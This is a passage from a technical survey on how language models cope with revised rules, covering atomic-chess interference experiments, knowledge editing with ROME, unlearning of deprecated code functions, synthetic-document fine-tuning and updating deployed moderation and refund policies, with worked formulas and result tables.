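Co and Konuganti (2026), in *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, collected 200 positions of this sort, where the best ordinary move is a severe blunder under atomic rules. Half came from ordinary games and half from atomic games on the chess site Lichess. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 chose a move in each position under both sets of rules. The score is based on the chance of winning:

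Win% loss = chance of winning after the best move − chance of winning after the chosen move

If the best move gives a 60% chance and the model's move gives 35%, the loss is 25 points. The models' average loss was 2.1 to 4.6 times as large under atomic rules as under ordinary rules on the same positions. A model that lost 4 points per move in ordinary chess would lose about 8 to 18 in atomic chess. A higher ratio doesn't always mean worse atomic play, because the ratio also rises if a model improves only at ordinary chess.

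Co and Konuganti used each position under both sets of rules, so strange positions can't explain the gap. Atomic chess could still be a harder game for anyone who has mostly seen ordinary chess. Two further comparisons help test this possibility.

In one test, the researchers removed the atomic chess rules from the prompt, and performance collapsed, so the models had been using the stated rules, but not well enough. In the other, they did not select for positions where atomic and ordinary chess conflict, and the effect was hidden. If atomic chess were simply harder, the models should have had visible trouble on these positions too. The trouble instead appeared where the ordinary move is a mistake under atomic rules, which is the best evidence of interference in any of the three experiments.

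This evidence is still not conclusive, because the selection guarantees that every position contains at least one move that is terrible under atomic rules but excellent under ordinary ones. A player who moved at random might therefore also lose more under atomic rules on these positions. Comparing a random player's losses under both sets of rules would show how much of the ratio comes from the selection. Counting how often the models chose the best ordinary move would measure the interference directly.

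Co and Konuganti describe the experiment in several papers, but all of them use the same two models and the same range of ratios, so they count as one finding. *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization* presents the selection of conflicting positions as a setting that other benchmarks could adjust. Including more of these positions measures how a model performs in the worst cases, where its habits and the stated rule disagree, instead of on average. Separating items serve the same purpose for revised rules.

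### Refuting a move and then playing it

The models' written reasoning showed a failure that Co and Konuganti call *unpropagated refutation*. The model considers a move, correctly works out that it is bad under atomic rules, and then plays it.

In ordinary chess, a white knight that can take a pawn next to Black's king may be harmless, because the king can take the knight back. In atomic chess, the knight's capture blows up the king and ends the game. A model playing Black might identify this capture as White's reply to a natural developing move and still submit that move.

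A language model may play a move that it has just refuted because it writes its reasoning and then its move as text, and nothing forces the move to follow from the reasoning. A refutation makes the move less likely but doesn't rule it out. Suppose the developing move starts with a probability of 80%, because it is an excellent move in thousands of ordinary games. The refutation lowers this to 40%, and the other 60% is spread over six alternatives at 10% each. The refuted move is still the most probable answer. On this account, finding a good alternative matters as much as spotting the blunder. Co and Konuganti's experiment doesn't test this account, and the written reasoning may also be an incomplete record of how the model chose.

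Lost positions can't explain large Win% losses, because the measure compares the chosen move with the best one available. If every move loses, the Win% loss is close to zero.

In *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs*, Co and Konuganti conclude that the models can use parts of an explicit rule but often fail to account for its consequences when choosing a move. They identified this pattern by reading the models' reasoning, so their evidence shows how some of the failures happened but doesn't reliably show how common the pattern is.

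More reasoning reduced the losses under atomic rules, but not to the level of ordinary chess. This is roughly what one would expect if reasoning helps a model work out consequences but only partly helps it act on them. The chess prompt points to the unusual rule, unlike the Chinese prompts without a hint, so the model can reason about the rule from the start. Pleiss and colleagues also found that reasoning improved play, but that each additional reasoning token brought a smaller relative benefit in unfamiliar positions.

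Moving the rule to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), which carries more authority, didn't solve the problem. *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess* describes a version for agents, in which the system prompt contained the atomic rule word for word and the models had a tool for submitting moves. The models still reasoned that a move broke the rule and then submitted it. A developer who checks only whether an agent's reasoning mentions the right rule would miss this error, because it appears in the action.

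### From invented rules to real revisions

Researchers invent rules partly because clean examples of real change are scarce. According to Jung and colleagues, the Korean Supreme Court issued 498 full-bench decisions between 1993 and 2023, and few of these clearly changed a rule. Jung and colleagues drew their 100 questions on timing from 54 precedents. *LawShift* could avoid this shortage by inventing revisions of every type.

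The kind of failure seen with invented rules is the finding that carries over best to revised ones. A model can have the governing rule in its prompt, restate it correctly and still apply a different one. This failure doesn't depend on the rule being invented, and an old rule described in decades of text could easily interfere with its replacement.

The size of the effect carries over much less well to real rules that have been revised. In atomic chess, one altered rule changes the value of almost every capture, and the player has to follow the consequences several moves ahead, whereas applying a new notice period takes one comparison. Putting the right version of a real rule in the prompt often works well enough, as it did with French tax law. The successors to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 would probably also show a smaller effect.

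How far the state-law result applies to revised rules depends on when the revision happened. An amendment made after the training cutoff is like a hypothetical rule, since the model has never seen it. An amendment made shortly before the cutoff is more like a minority rule. It appears in only a little text, much of which also explains the old rule, because articles about a change usually describe what it replaces. If the order of the scores holds, a model given the new text could do worse on an amendment it has already read a little about than on one it has never seen. This is speculative, but would be easy to test by putting amendments from both sides of a model's cutoff in the prompt.

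*LawShift*'s finding about wording has a partial parallel in real law. In another part of the Korean benchmark, models had to identify the cause of a legal change from a description of it. With low reasoning effort, Gemini 3 Flash recognized 90.5% of changes to the text of the law but 44.9% of reversals of precedent, where the text stays the same but the courts read it differently. For GPT-5, the figures were 71.4% and 53.9%. But Qwen3-30B with reasoning did better on reversals.

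The experiments don't test whether models can decide if the old or new version of a rule applies, which disputes over real revisions usually require. Each prompt gives the model a single rule and, in effect, tells it to use that one. Models often chose the wrong version in the Chinese and Korean tests. A model that always followed the rule in its prompt would do perfectly in atomic chess but could still apply the wrong law to a guarantee from 2016.

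## Writing a revised rule into the model's weights

A model can have the new rule in its prompt and still apply the old one. Developers have therefore tried to replace the old rule in the model's weights so that it can't interfere. If this worked, they also wouldn't have to supply the new text with every question. Knowledge editing makes small, targeted changes to the weights, while other methods retrain the model more broadly.

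### How ROME replaces one fact

Several later editing methods build on Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, which processes text in a series of layers, stores a fact such as the Space Needle's location in Seattle. They scrambled the model's representation of the name "Space Needle", which tends to stop it from producing the answer, and then restored the original internal numbers at one place at a time. Restoring them just before the answer helped, as expected. Restoring them in the middle layers at the end of the name also helped, which was a new finding.

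ROME treats part of one middle layer as a lookup table, represented by a matrix *W*. The layer turns the subject into a list of numbers, the *key*, and multiplying the key by *W* gives another list, the *value*, which later layers use to produce the answer. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. It computes the key *k*₁ for "Space Needle" by averaging the layer's numbers over several short texts that end with the name.
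2. It searches for a value *v*₁ that makes the model answer "Paris". The search penalizes changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model's general idea of the subject survives.
3. It changes *W* so that *k*₁ returns *v*₁, while disturbing the other stored keys as little as possible.

If *K* and *V* hold the existing keys and values, the third step is:

minimize ‖*W*′*K* − *V*‖ subject to *W*′*k*₁ = *v*₁

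The solution is:

*W*′ = *W* + *Λ*(*C*⁻¹*k*₁)ᵀ, where *Λ* = (*v*₁ − *Wk*₁) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*₁)ᵀ*k*₁)

*Λ* is the scaled difference between the new value and the old one. *C* equals *KK*ᵀ and reflects which keys are common. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text.

For example, suppose each key and value is a list of two numbers, and *W* and *C* are both the identity matrix, so every key returns itself. The key (1, 0) stands for a tenant's notice period, and its new value is (0, 1). Then *Λ* = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the edited matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

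| Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), edited | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), unrelated | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6), related | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) |

The edit changes the output for each key by *Λ* times that key's overlap with the edited key. The related key has an overlap of 0.8, so its output changes by 80% as much as the edited key's.

Whether that is good depends on what the related key stands for. If it stands for a rewording of the same question, the developer wants the change. If it stands for the landlord's notice period, which the legislature left alone, the edit has damaged a correct rule. If it stands for the notice period for furnished rooms, which the same act raised to six weeks, its value should change, but not to the one used in the edit. The formula can't distinguish these cases because it depends only on the keys and how common they are.

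A different *C* shifts some of the side effects to other keys. If ordinary text tends to use both components together, *C* might have the rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The related key would then receive 50% of the change, but the output for the key (0, 1), which the previous *C* left unchanged, would move to (0.5, 0.5). ROME protects what is common in Wikipedia, which may not match the rules that a revision left in place.

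On a test of 10,000 facts, ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer 99.8% of the time, and plain fine-tuning of a single layer did so 99.6% of the time. Getting a model to repeat an edited fact was therefore already easy in 2022, and most later research has studied what else an edit should or shouldn't change.

### Reciting a new article and applying it

Legal text was an early test of whether these methods work on rules. For *LeKUBE* (2024), Wang, Su and colleagues had annotators from law schools invent changes to 180 articles of China's Criminal Law and Civil Code. Each change came with a multiple-choice question about a legal scenario, written so that the old and new articles give different answers. The benchmark has five tests:

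- **Accuracy.** The model recites the new article, and identifies the article from its text.
- **Generality.** It says whether a given detail has changed, and answers the scenario question.
- **Locality.** It answers questions about 60 articles that did not change.
- **Scalability.** The researchers compare updating one chapter at a time with updating all nine at once.
- **Retainability.** They check whether updates to the Criminal Law survive later updates to the Civil Code.

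The researchers compared two retrieval systems with five ways of changing the weights. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, while LoRA trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. KN edits individual neurons. Self-Edit has the model write questions and answers about the new article, then fine-tunes it on them. For ROME, the fifth method, the researchers used the article's name as the subject and its full text as the answer. For two of the four models, the table shows the percentage of articles the model recited exactly and the percentage of scenario questions it answered correctly.

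| Method | BaiChuan2: recited | BaiChuan2: applied | LegalAID: recited | LegalAID: applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 1.1 | 42.2 | 1.1 | 37.2 |
| Correct article in prompt | 32.2 | 64.4 | 50.6 | 43.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 76.7 | 44.4 | 93.9 | 40.0 |
| Self-Edit | 100.0 | 46.7 | 70.0 | 37.8 |
| LoRA | 1.1 | 42.2 | 1.7 | 35.0 |
| ROME | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

After Self-Edit, BaiChuan2 recited all 180 new articles word for word, but it answered only 84 scenario questions correctly, up from 76 before. Without Self-Edit but with the right article in the prompt, it answered 116 correctly, although it could recite fewer than a third of the articles exactly.

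Weak legal reasoning accounts for part of this. A model that faithfully applied the old articles would get almost every scenario question wrong, so a score of 42.2% without any update means BaiChuan2 often wasn't applying the old text. The benchmark doesn't show how many of the errors after an update came from applying the old rule.

ROME's scores were zero because its edits broke the model. When the researchers edited one chapter at a time, BaiChuan2 still got 35.6% of the scenario questions right, but with all the chapters edited it got none. The edits also had to insert articles of about 124 Chinese characters, which are much longer than a one-word answer such as "Paris". KN had the best locality of the methods that change weights, but its other scores were close to the unedited model's, so it preserved the old knowledge mainly by changing very little.

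### Changed functions

*CodeUpdateArena* (Liu, Pandit and colleagues, 2024) examines the same question in programming models. GPT-4 invented 161 changes to 54 Python functions, such as a `reverse` option for `numpy.argsort`, and wrote 670 programming tasks that call for them. A solution counts only if it passes every test with the changed function installed and fails at least one with the original, which shows that the program depends on the change.

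The researchers made one function change at a time and trained the model either on documentation of the change or on solved tasks that used the changed function. The test tasks were different from the solved tasks used in training. The table gives the percentage of test tasks the model solved on a single attempt.

| Model | No update | Documentation in prompt | Trained on documentation | Trained on solved tasks |
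|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 4.4 | 6.7 | 4.3 | 22.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1 | 2.9 | 10.3 | 3.1 | 27.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 | 3.2 | 11.8 | 3.6 | 29.4 |

Training on the documentation barely helped, while training on solved tasks worked better than even putting the documentation in the prompt. Some of that gain came from practice with this kind of task. In a smaller run, DeepSeek-Coder v1.5 scored about 10% after training only on examples of other changes, compared with about 35% when the training included examples of the change being tested.

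Updating the weights to reflect a change to a single function made two models much worse at unrelated programming problems. On HumanEval, a standard set of such problems, CodeLlama's score fell from 39.8% to 17.0% and DeepSeek-Coder v1.5's fell from 67.1% to 37.3%. DeepSeek-Coder v1's score rose slightly.

Both benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest because they tested small models that are long out of date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 58.7% of the programming tasks with the documentation in its prompt, so the low figures in that column reflect the models more than the method. *CODESYNC* (2025) later applied five fine-tuning methods to five open models. Some results matched leading models of the time, but the scores were still low. *ReCode* (2025) used reinforcement learning to make models better at following update notes in the prompt, rather than storing each change in the weights.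 A developer could in principle train that skill once and rely on it for later changes.

### Why a rule is harder to edit than a fact

An edit can replace a single fact, such as the Space Needle's location, but a rule has conditions and exceptions, and other rules depend on it. If the tenant's notice period rises from one month to two, a tenant leaving on 31 August must give notice by 30 June instead of 31 July. The revision also changes how much rent someone who leaves early still owes and the effect of any section that refers to "the period for notice". An exception for homes that are unfit to live in may stay the same, and nothing should change for notices given before 2024.

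Even simple facts have consequences that edits tend to miss. MQuAKE, a benchmark from 2023, tests edits with multi-step questions. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the example "In which country was the music genre played by Hamid Drake created?" If an edit changes Drake's genre, the country may have to change too, even though the edit didn't mention it. A 2024 study by Cohen and colleagues examined these ripple effects more generally. According to *CodeUpdateArena*, the two studies found that teaching a model to repeat a new fact does not make it use the fact in other tasks or update related ones. The failure of training on documentation fits this pattern.

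In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) suggest a reason why rules are especially difficult to edit. They changed 200 rules from mathematics and physics. For example, they changed the geometric mean of two numbers from √(*ab*) to √(*a* + *b*), so that 16 and 9 give 5 instead of 12. Each rule appears as a formula, a description in words and a worked instance.

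Using the same scramble-and-restore method as Meng and colleagues, they found that these forms depend on different layers. In GPT-J, a six-billion-weight model, formulas and descriptions depended most on layers 2 to 4, and instances on layers 13 to 15. Three other models showed a similar separation. Editing one layer could therefore teach a model to state the new formula while it still calculated with the old one, which resembles the gap between reciting and applying in *LeKUBE*.

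The researchers' method makes one edit in the early layers for the formula and description, and another in the middle layers for the instance. Compared with the best existing method, it improved the application of the changed rules to numbers by 13.9 percentage points and consistency between the three forms by 50.2 points. The second figure probably overstates the improvement, because the new method edits all three forms together. The researchers used the existing methods to edit each form separately and averaged the results, which gave those methods less opportunity to make the forms consistent.

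A formula is also a much simpler rule than a statute, since it has no exceptions and no effective date. Someone must write down the logical consequences of an edit before a model can be tested on them. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) describes this work as laborious and hard to scale, which may explain why so few such tests exist for law.

### Editing deprecated functions

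In *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test, using real software changes instead of invented ones. They tried ten editing methods on three small code models. They took the list of 145 deprecated functions and replacements from the first study of deprecated usage, and kept only prompts for which a model wrote the deprecated function in all three attempts. The first three columns of the table show how often the edited Qwen2.5-Coder wrote the replacement. The last column shows how often it still called the same function in unrelated code as it had before the edit.

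| Method | Edited prompt | Same prompt, rephrased | Other code needing the function | Unrelated code unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.7% | 5.1% | 2.6% | 99.3% |
| ROME | 2.0% | 2.9% | 4.4% | 43.8% |
| GRACE | 97.8% | 6.3% | 2.8% | 99.2% |
| AdaLoRA | 98.1% | 89.5% | 71.4% | 49.2% |
| AdaLoRA-L | 98.2% | 90.8% | 74.3% | 88.1% |

ROME failed outright. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) calls methods of this type "fundamentally inapplicable" to code because they replace one fact about one subject, such as "Space Needle", and the lines before a function call have no comparable subject.

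GRACE stores its edits in a separate memory and uses one when the input is close enough to a stored key. The edited model wrote the replacement nearly every time when given the exact prompt used for the edit, but only 6.3% of the time after GPT-4.1 had reworded the code as much as possible without changing its meaning. Tests that used only the edited prompts would miss this failure.

Edits made with AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that concentrates its changes on the most important layers, carried over to other code but also changed half of the unrelated completions. Lin and colleagues' version, AdaLoRA-L, leaves the layers that matter for all functions unchanged and avoided most of this damage. On other code, models edited with AdaLoRA-L produced the replacement's name 74.3% of the time but the whole correct line only 21.4% of the time, though some of the lines that differed may also have been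 valid.

### Unlearning deprecated functions

Unlearning trains a model to stop producing something, without prescribing what it should produce instead. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, argue that this suits code because a gap in a program usually has several reasonable completions. In one of their examples, a function checks whether an object has reached its goal. In five attempts, the model used the deprecated `torch.norm` once, its replacement `torch.linalg.norm` once and other approaches three times. Training the model to always write the replacement would discard the other approaches.

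They tested eight existing unlearning methods on three small code models. The best overall, called *gradient difference*, minimizes:

loss = *L*(retain) − *L*(forget)

*L* is the usual training loss, which rises as the model gives a text a lower probability. Minimizing the total loss makes the retain examples more likely and the forget examples less likely. If the probability of a deprecated call falls from 20% to 2%, its −log *p* rises from 1.61 to 3.91, which lowers the total loss by 2.30. The forget term has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing the old call's probability long after the call has become rare, and this can damage the model's other abilities. The retain term is meant to limit that damage.

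The researchers built the examples separately for each model:

1. They collected 65,596 functions from public code that call a replacement, and cut each one off just before the call.
2. The model completed each piece of code five times. They kept the cases in which it used the deprecated function at least once.
3. The deprecated completion became the forget example. The retain example was a completion that used whichever other function appeared most often in the five attempts.
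4. They trained on half the cases and held the other half back for testing.

This produced between 2,117 and 3,043 forget examples per model. Training took an average of about eight hours on one graphics card. The table gives the results for gradient difference in percent, with deprecated and replacement calls measured on the held-back code.

| Model | Deprecated calls | Replacement calls | Unrelated code unchanged | HumanEval |
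|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 33.9 → 5.1 | 20.0 → 35.8 | 95.2 | 51.8 → 51.2 |
| StarCoder2 | 28.1 → 3.8 | 14.5 → 15.1 | 85.2 | 31.7 → 31.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 30.3 → 2.3 | 16.7 → 19.6 | 76.5 | 57.3 → 57.9 |

Old usage fell by 85% to 92%, with similar drops on held-back code and the training examples. General programming ability hardly changed, but there were side effects on behavior closer to the target. DeepSeek-Coder called a different function in almost a quarter of the unrelated completions.

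It is less clear what the models wrote in place of the deprecated calls. StarCoder2's rate of deprecated calls fell by 24 percentage points, but its rate of replacement calls rose by less than one point. The rest may be sensible alternatives or may be wrong, and the researchers didn't run the code to find out. Between 22% and 48% of the other functions in a model's original five attempts reappeared after unlearning. An unchanged model would also miss some of these functions in five new attempts, but the study doesn't report how many, so these figures don't show how much of the loss was due to unlearning.

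Harsher methods show why the retain term matters. Gradient ascent, which uses only the forget term, lowered Qwen2.5-Coder's HumanEval score from 51.8% to 42.7%. Training on random labels almost eliminated deprecated calls but cut the score to 0.6%.

### When one edit becomes thousands

Liu and colleagues also retested AdaLoRA-L, and it did far worse than in the original study, although three researchers worked on both. It still replaced deprecated functions effectively, but it left only 43.0% of unrelated code unchanged with Qwen2.5-Coder, down from 88.1%, and 43.3% with DeepSeek-Coder, down from 80.0%. Qwen2.5-Coder's HumanEval score fell to 4.3% and DeepSeek-Coder's to zero.

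Liu and colleagues attribute the damage to large-scale editing, which repeatedly pushes the model toward fixed replacements. The first study reported its costs per edit and seems to have evaluated each edit separately. The two studies also chose their prompts differently, so scale may not explain the whole difference. Still, ROME's collapse on the Chinese statutes followed the same pattern. Anyone maintaining a real model would need to make many edits and keep them all, so a success rate from isolated edits is a poor guide to performance in use.

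### Functions deprecated after the cutoff

Functions deprecated after a model's training cutoff were harder to unlearn than those deprecated before it. After unlearning with gradient difference, StarCoder2 still used the later-deprecated functions in 16.0% of completions, compared with 3.5% for the earlier ones. For DeepSeek-Coder, the figures were 12.2% and 1.7%. Liu and colleagues suggest that when a function is deprecated before the cutoff, the training data already contains some code that uses its replacement, which makes the old function easier to unlearn.

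That would fit an explanation based on attestation, but the later group contains only three functions for StarCoder2 and seven for DeepSeek-Coder. Results also varied by library. On held-back code, Qwen2.5-Coder still used deprecated functions in 21.2% of SciPy completions and 2.4% of TensorFlow completions. If the few late deprecations came mostly from a difficult library, that library could explain the gap. Like the German amendments, changes made after the cutoff can't distinguish among the three explanations for a model's default.

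### Unlearning with a replacement

Tran, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs*, combine unlearning with a push toward the new function. Their method, CURE, adds a second term to the unlearning loss:

−log *σ*(*m*(new) − *m*(old))

*m* is the average log-probability per token of a completion, and *σ* turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The term is 0.69 when the two completions are equally likely and approaches zero as the new one becomes much more likely than the other.

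Before training, 57.4% of StarCoder2's completions on the forget examples used the deprecated function and 7.2% used the replacement. Plain unlearning with a method called PROD reduced deprecated calls to 11.7%, but 69.7% of the completions then used neither function. With the extra term, deprecated calls fell to 4.2% and use of the replacement rose to 51.6%. The share of HumanEval problems that StarCoder2 solved in one attempt fell from 18.0% to 15.2%, a relative drop of about a sixth, which Tran and colleagues count as minor.

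The forget examples came mostly from code that had originally called the deprecated function. Models use old functions mainly in such code, as the deprecated usage rate showed, and a project pinned to an old release may need them. On current code, the four models in this study wrote deprecated functions in only 4.9% to 10.8% of completions before unlearning. Much of the reported reduction therefore comes from code where the old function may have been correct, and training a model to write the replacement there could cause new-rule errors.

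### Training on documents that state the new rule

Another option is to make the new rule appear more often in the model's training data. In *synthetic-document fine-tuning*, a developer has a language model write a large and varied set of texts that treat the new rule as established, such as textbook passages, news reports and advice columns, and then trains the target model on them.

In the earlier example, 90 passages give the old notice period and 10 give the new one. If a model followed frequencies alone, 81 more passages with the new rule would give it a majority, and 800 more would bring it to 90%. Fewer might be enough in practice, because recent training can outweigh earlier training, as the experiments with court decisions in reverse date order showed.

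The results for Self-Edit and *CodeUpdateArena* suggest that the content of the documents matters as much as their number. Full fine-tuning on the text of an article taught models to recite it. Self-Edit added questions and answers about the article, and it was the only weight-changing method that Wang and colleagues credit with improving the scenario answers, though only slightly and not for every model. For code, training on solved tasks succeeded where training on documentation failed. Many documents that only repeat "the notice period is two months" would probably have the same weakness as a single one. Documents that work through a tenant's dates, apply the exception and follow the cross-references would give the model practice in using the rule.

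This approach changes many weights by small amounts and doesn't need to locate the old rule, so it avoids ROME's difficulty with rules that lack a single subject. It can still harm the model's other abilities. Training on solved tasks in *CodeUpdateArena*, a small version of the same approach, nearly halved one model's HumanEval score.

### Whether the old version survives

A tenant who gave notice in November 2023 still needs the old rule, but the edit in the two-number example erases it. The first row of the edited matrix is (0, 0), so every value it returns starts with zero, and no key can produce the old value (1, 0). A real model has thousands of numbers in each list and many layers, so traces of the old rule probably remain elsewhere. Models that Davidson and colleagues trained on updated facts still confirmed the old facts. But a trace that affects the output only occasionally doesn't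 help the tenant, because the model must apply the old rule whenever the date requires it.

An edit is easy to undo if the developer has kept a record of it. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) writes ROME's change as a column of numbers multiplied by a row. Subtracting that product restores the original matrix exactly. LoRA keeps its changes in separate matrices, which a developer can detach. Either way, the model has one version of the rule at a time, and outside software has to choose which one to use based on the date of the case, as a version filter does for documents.

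Switching between versions doesn't help with questions about both, such as how much longer the notice period has become. *LeKUBE* comes close to testing this with questions about whether a detail of an article has changed. BaiChuan2 answered 55.3% of these correctly before any update, 58.4% after full fine-tuning and 55.6% after Self-Edit, even though it could then recite every new article. Putting the new article in the prompt raised the score to 66.8%.

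Unlearning is riskier for past cases because it is meant to remove the old version. A project pinned to PyTorch 1.8, for example, needs `torch.lstsq`, but neither Tran and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested whether their models could still write a deprecated function when a project required it. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, training on old and new facts together worked far better on questions about the earlier period than knowledge editing did, which is the most encouraging result for past cases. Synthetic documents could do the same by stating both notice periods with their dates and working through cases from before and after 1 January 2024.

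## Changing the policy of a deployed model

Some rules govern a model's own work. A social network gives a model moderation rules, a shop gives it refund terms, and a developer trains it to follow a document on how it should behave. Whoever revises such a policy usually controls the model's prompt and the documents it can search, and sometimes its weights, so they can choose how the model receives the change.

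Suppose a shop refunds purchases returned within 30 days, then shortens the limit to 14 days for purchases made on or after 1 March 2026. The limit for each return depends on the purchase date.

| Purchase | Return | Day | 30-day window | 14-day window | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | 30 March | 20 | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| 10 February | 2 March | 20 | Accept | Refuse | Accept |
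| 10 March | 15 March | 5 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 10 February | 22 March | 40 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The two returns on day 20 are separating items. A model that accepts the return of the March purchase makes an old-rule error, and the shop pays a refund it doesn't owe. If the model refuses the February return, it makes a new-rule error and denies the customer a refund the shop owes. A model could easily make the second error, because the customer asks on 2 March, when the shop already advertises 14 days.

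Customers complain about refusals but rarely about refunds they weren't entitled to. If a shop shortens its refund window, complaints will therefore reveal cases where the model wrongly applied the new rule, but not those where it wrongly applied the old one. The reverse is true if the shop lengthens the window.

### Policies in the weights and policies in the prompt

OpenAI and Anthropic train some policies into their models' weights. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches reasoning models the text of safety specifications and trains them to reason about those specifications before answering. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) shows how this can work with two models. A stronger model receives a request and the relevant policy, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. A weaker model trains on the request, reasoning and answer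 so that it learns to apply a policy that isn't in its prompt.

Anthropic trains its Claude models with a document it calls a constitution. In January 2026 it replaced a list of standalone principles with a text that explains why Claude should act in certain ways, as it announced in *Claude's new constitution*. A model trained on the earlier text can follow the new one only if Anthropic retrains it or puts the new text in its prompt.

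OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models that take a written policy with each piece of content and reason about whether the content breaks it. A developer can change the policy by editing the text. A conventional moderation classifier learns only from thousands of labeled examples, so a policy change requires new labels and more training. OpenAI says it can update a policy in Safety Reasoner, a similar internal tool, faster than it could retrain a classifier.

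This flexibility has drawbacks. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and in some of its launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing power. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model classified a text correctly under every supplied policy 46.3% of the time, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner and 32.5% for the larger model's predecessor, which lacked the extra training. The measure is strict, since a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five independent policies would score only 47%. According to the same document, the model's written reasoning can misstate the policy it was given, so a developer can't confirm that the model is following a revised policy just by reading that reasoning.

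OpenAI's two documents on gpt-oss-safeguard don't compare behavior before and after a policy revision. OpenAI and Anthropic also don't appear to have published such a comparison for the documents they train into their models. The closest evidence comes from research on much smaller models.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on policies for tasks that involve images, then gave it revised policies in the prompt. Two of the policies, one text-only and one with example images, were decision trees that determined, for example, which response to give based on the objects in a picture. A third set rules for choosing among 13 software tools, including which version of a tool to use for which customer. The table gives scores out of 100 for one version of their training method.

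| Policy | Learned policy, not in prompt | Learned policy, also in prompt | Revised policy in prompt | Untrained model, revised policy in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, text only | 65.9 | 35.2 | 48.7 | 13.2 |
| Decision tree with images | 84.7 | 69.9 | 82.7 | 6.6 |
| Tool rules | 81.1 | 66.8 | 63.0 | 19.4 |

On the tool rules, adding a revised policy to the prompt lowered the score by 18 points, and adding the policy the model had already learned lowered it by 14. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from adding any policy text to a model trained to work without it, rather than from interference by the learned policy. On the decision trees, the model did better with the revised policy than with the learned one. The original and revised policies were about equally hard for the untrained model, so a difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain this.

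These results are encouraging for a developer who has trained a policy into a model and needs to override it quickly, but they depend on the training method. After simple fine-tuning on answers without reasoning, the model scored only 5.4 on the revised text-only policy, worse than with no training. Wang and colleagues also don't count how many wrong answers followed the old policy, so some of the errors may come from the model applying the old rules.

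### A moderation policy before and after revision

In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a before-and-after test on moderation rules at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. They collected 50,000 public posts that touch on hostility between men and women, and expert moderators sorted them into four levels of risk. A policy revision involving detailed exemptions changed the correct level for 10,000 of them.

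Their own system, CaseLaw, keeps the policy in a library of 40,000 decided cases:

1. A language model turns a new post into a structured summary that preserves the risky phrases word for word.
2. The system finds the 16 most similar cases in the library.
3. Each case that is similar enough casts a vote for its own risk level. The required similarity varies by case, and is higher for cases whose risk is only implied.
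4. The level with the most votes wins. If no case is similar enough, the post goes to a human reviewer.

When the policy changes, the company updates the labels in the library and does not change the models. The table shows the share of posts that each system labeled correctly, averaged over the four risk levels.

| System | Original policy | Revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt | 49.8 | 46.1 |
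| Examples from the original library in the prompt | 64.9 | 53.8 |
| Fine-tuned model | 76.6 | 65.6 |
| Class-RAG (fine-tuned classifier with an editable library) | 78.6 | 66.1 |
| CaseLaw | 83.9 | 82.8 |

A fine-tuned model that still applied the old policy would classify about 77% of the unchanged posts correctly. Those posts make up 80% of the total, so it would score about 61%, plus a little for any changed posts it got right by chance. The model actually scored 65.6%, only slightly higher, so it seems to have adapted very little. Class-RAG's score fell by a similar amount even though its library can be edited, perhaps because a trained classifier still makes the final decision.

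Apart from CaseLaw, the model with the policy in its prompt lost the fewest points, but it was so inaccurate to begin with that the fine-tuned model still did far better after the revision. A company that replaces a trained classifier with a prompted model to stay current could make more wrong decisions overall, so it should first test both on the new policy.

CaseLaw's drop was also small partly because it had new labels for the cases in its library, which the other systems lacked. If the revision affected the library in the same proportion as the rest of the posts, about 8,000 cases needed new labels. The experiment had those labels ready, but a company won't have them the day after it revises its policy.

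### Testing the shop's model

Suppose the shop tests its model on 100 returns. Eighty have the same answer under both windows, such as returns on day 5 or day 40. The other twenty are returns made between days 15 and 30. Ten of these are March purchases, which can show whether the model wrongly applies the old rule, and ten are February purchases, which can show whether it wrongly applies the new one.

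| Model's behavior | Correct on the 80 | Correct on the 10 March purchases | Correct on the 10 February purchases | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always applies 30 days | 80 | 0 | 10 | 90% |
| Always applies 14 days | 80 | 10 | 0 | 90% |
| Picks a window at random | 80 | About 5 | About 5 | About 90% |
| Goes by the purchase date | 80 | 10 | 10 | 100% |

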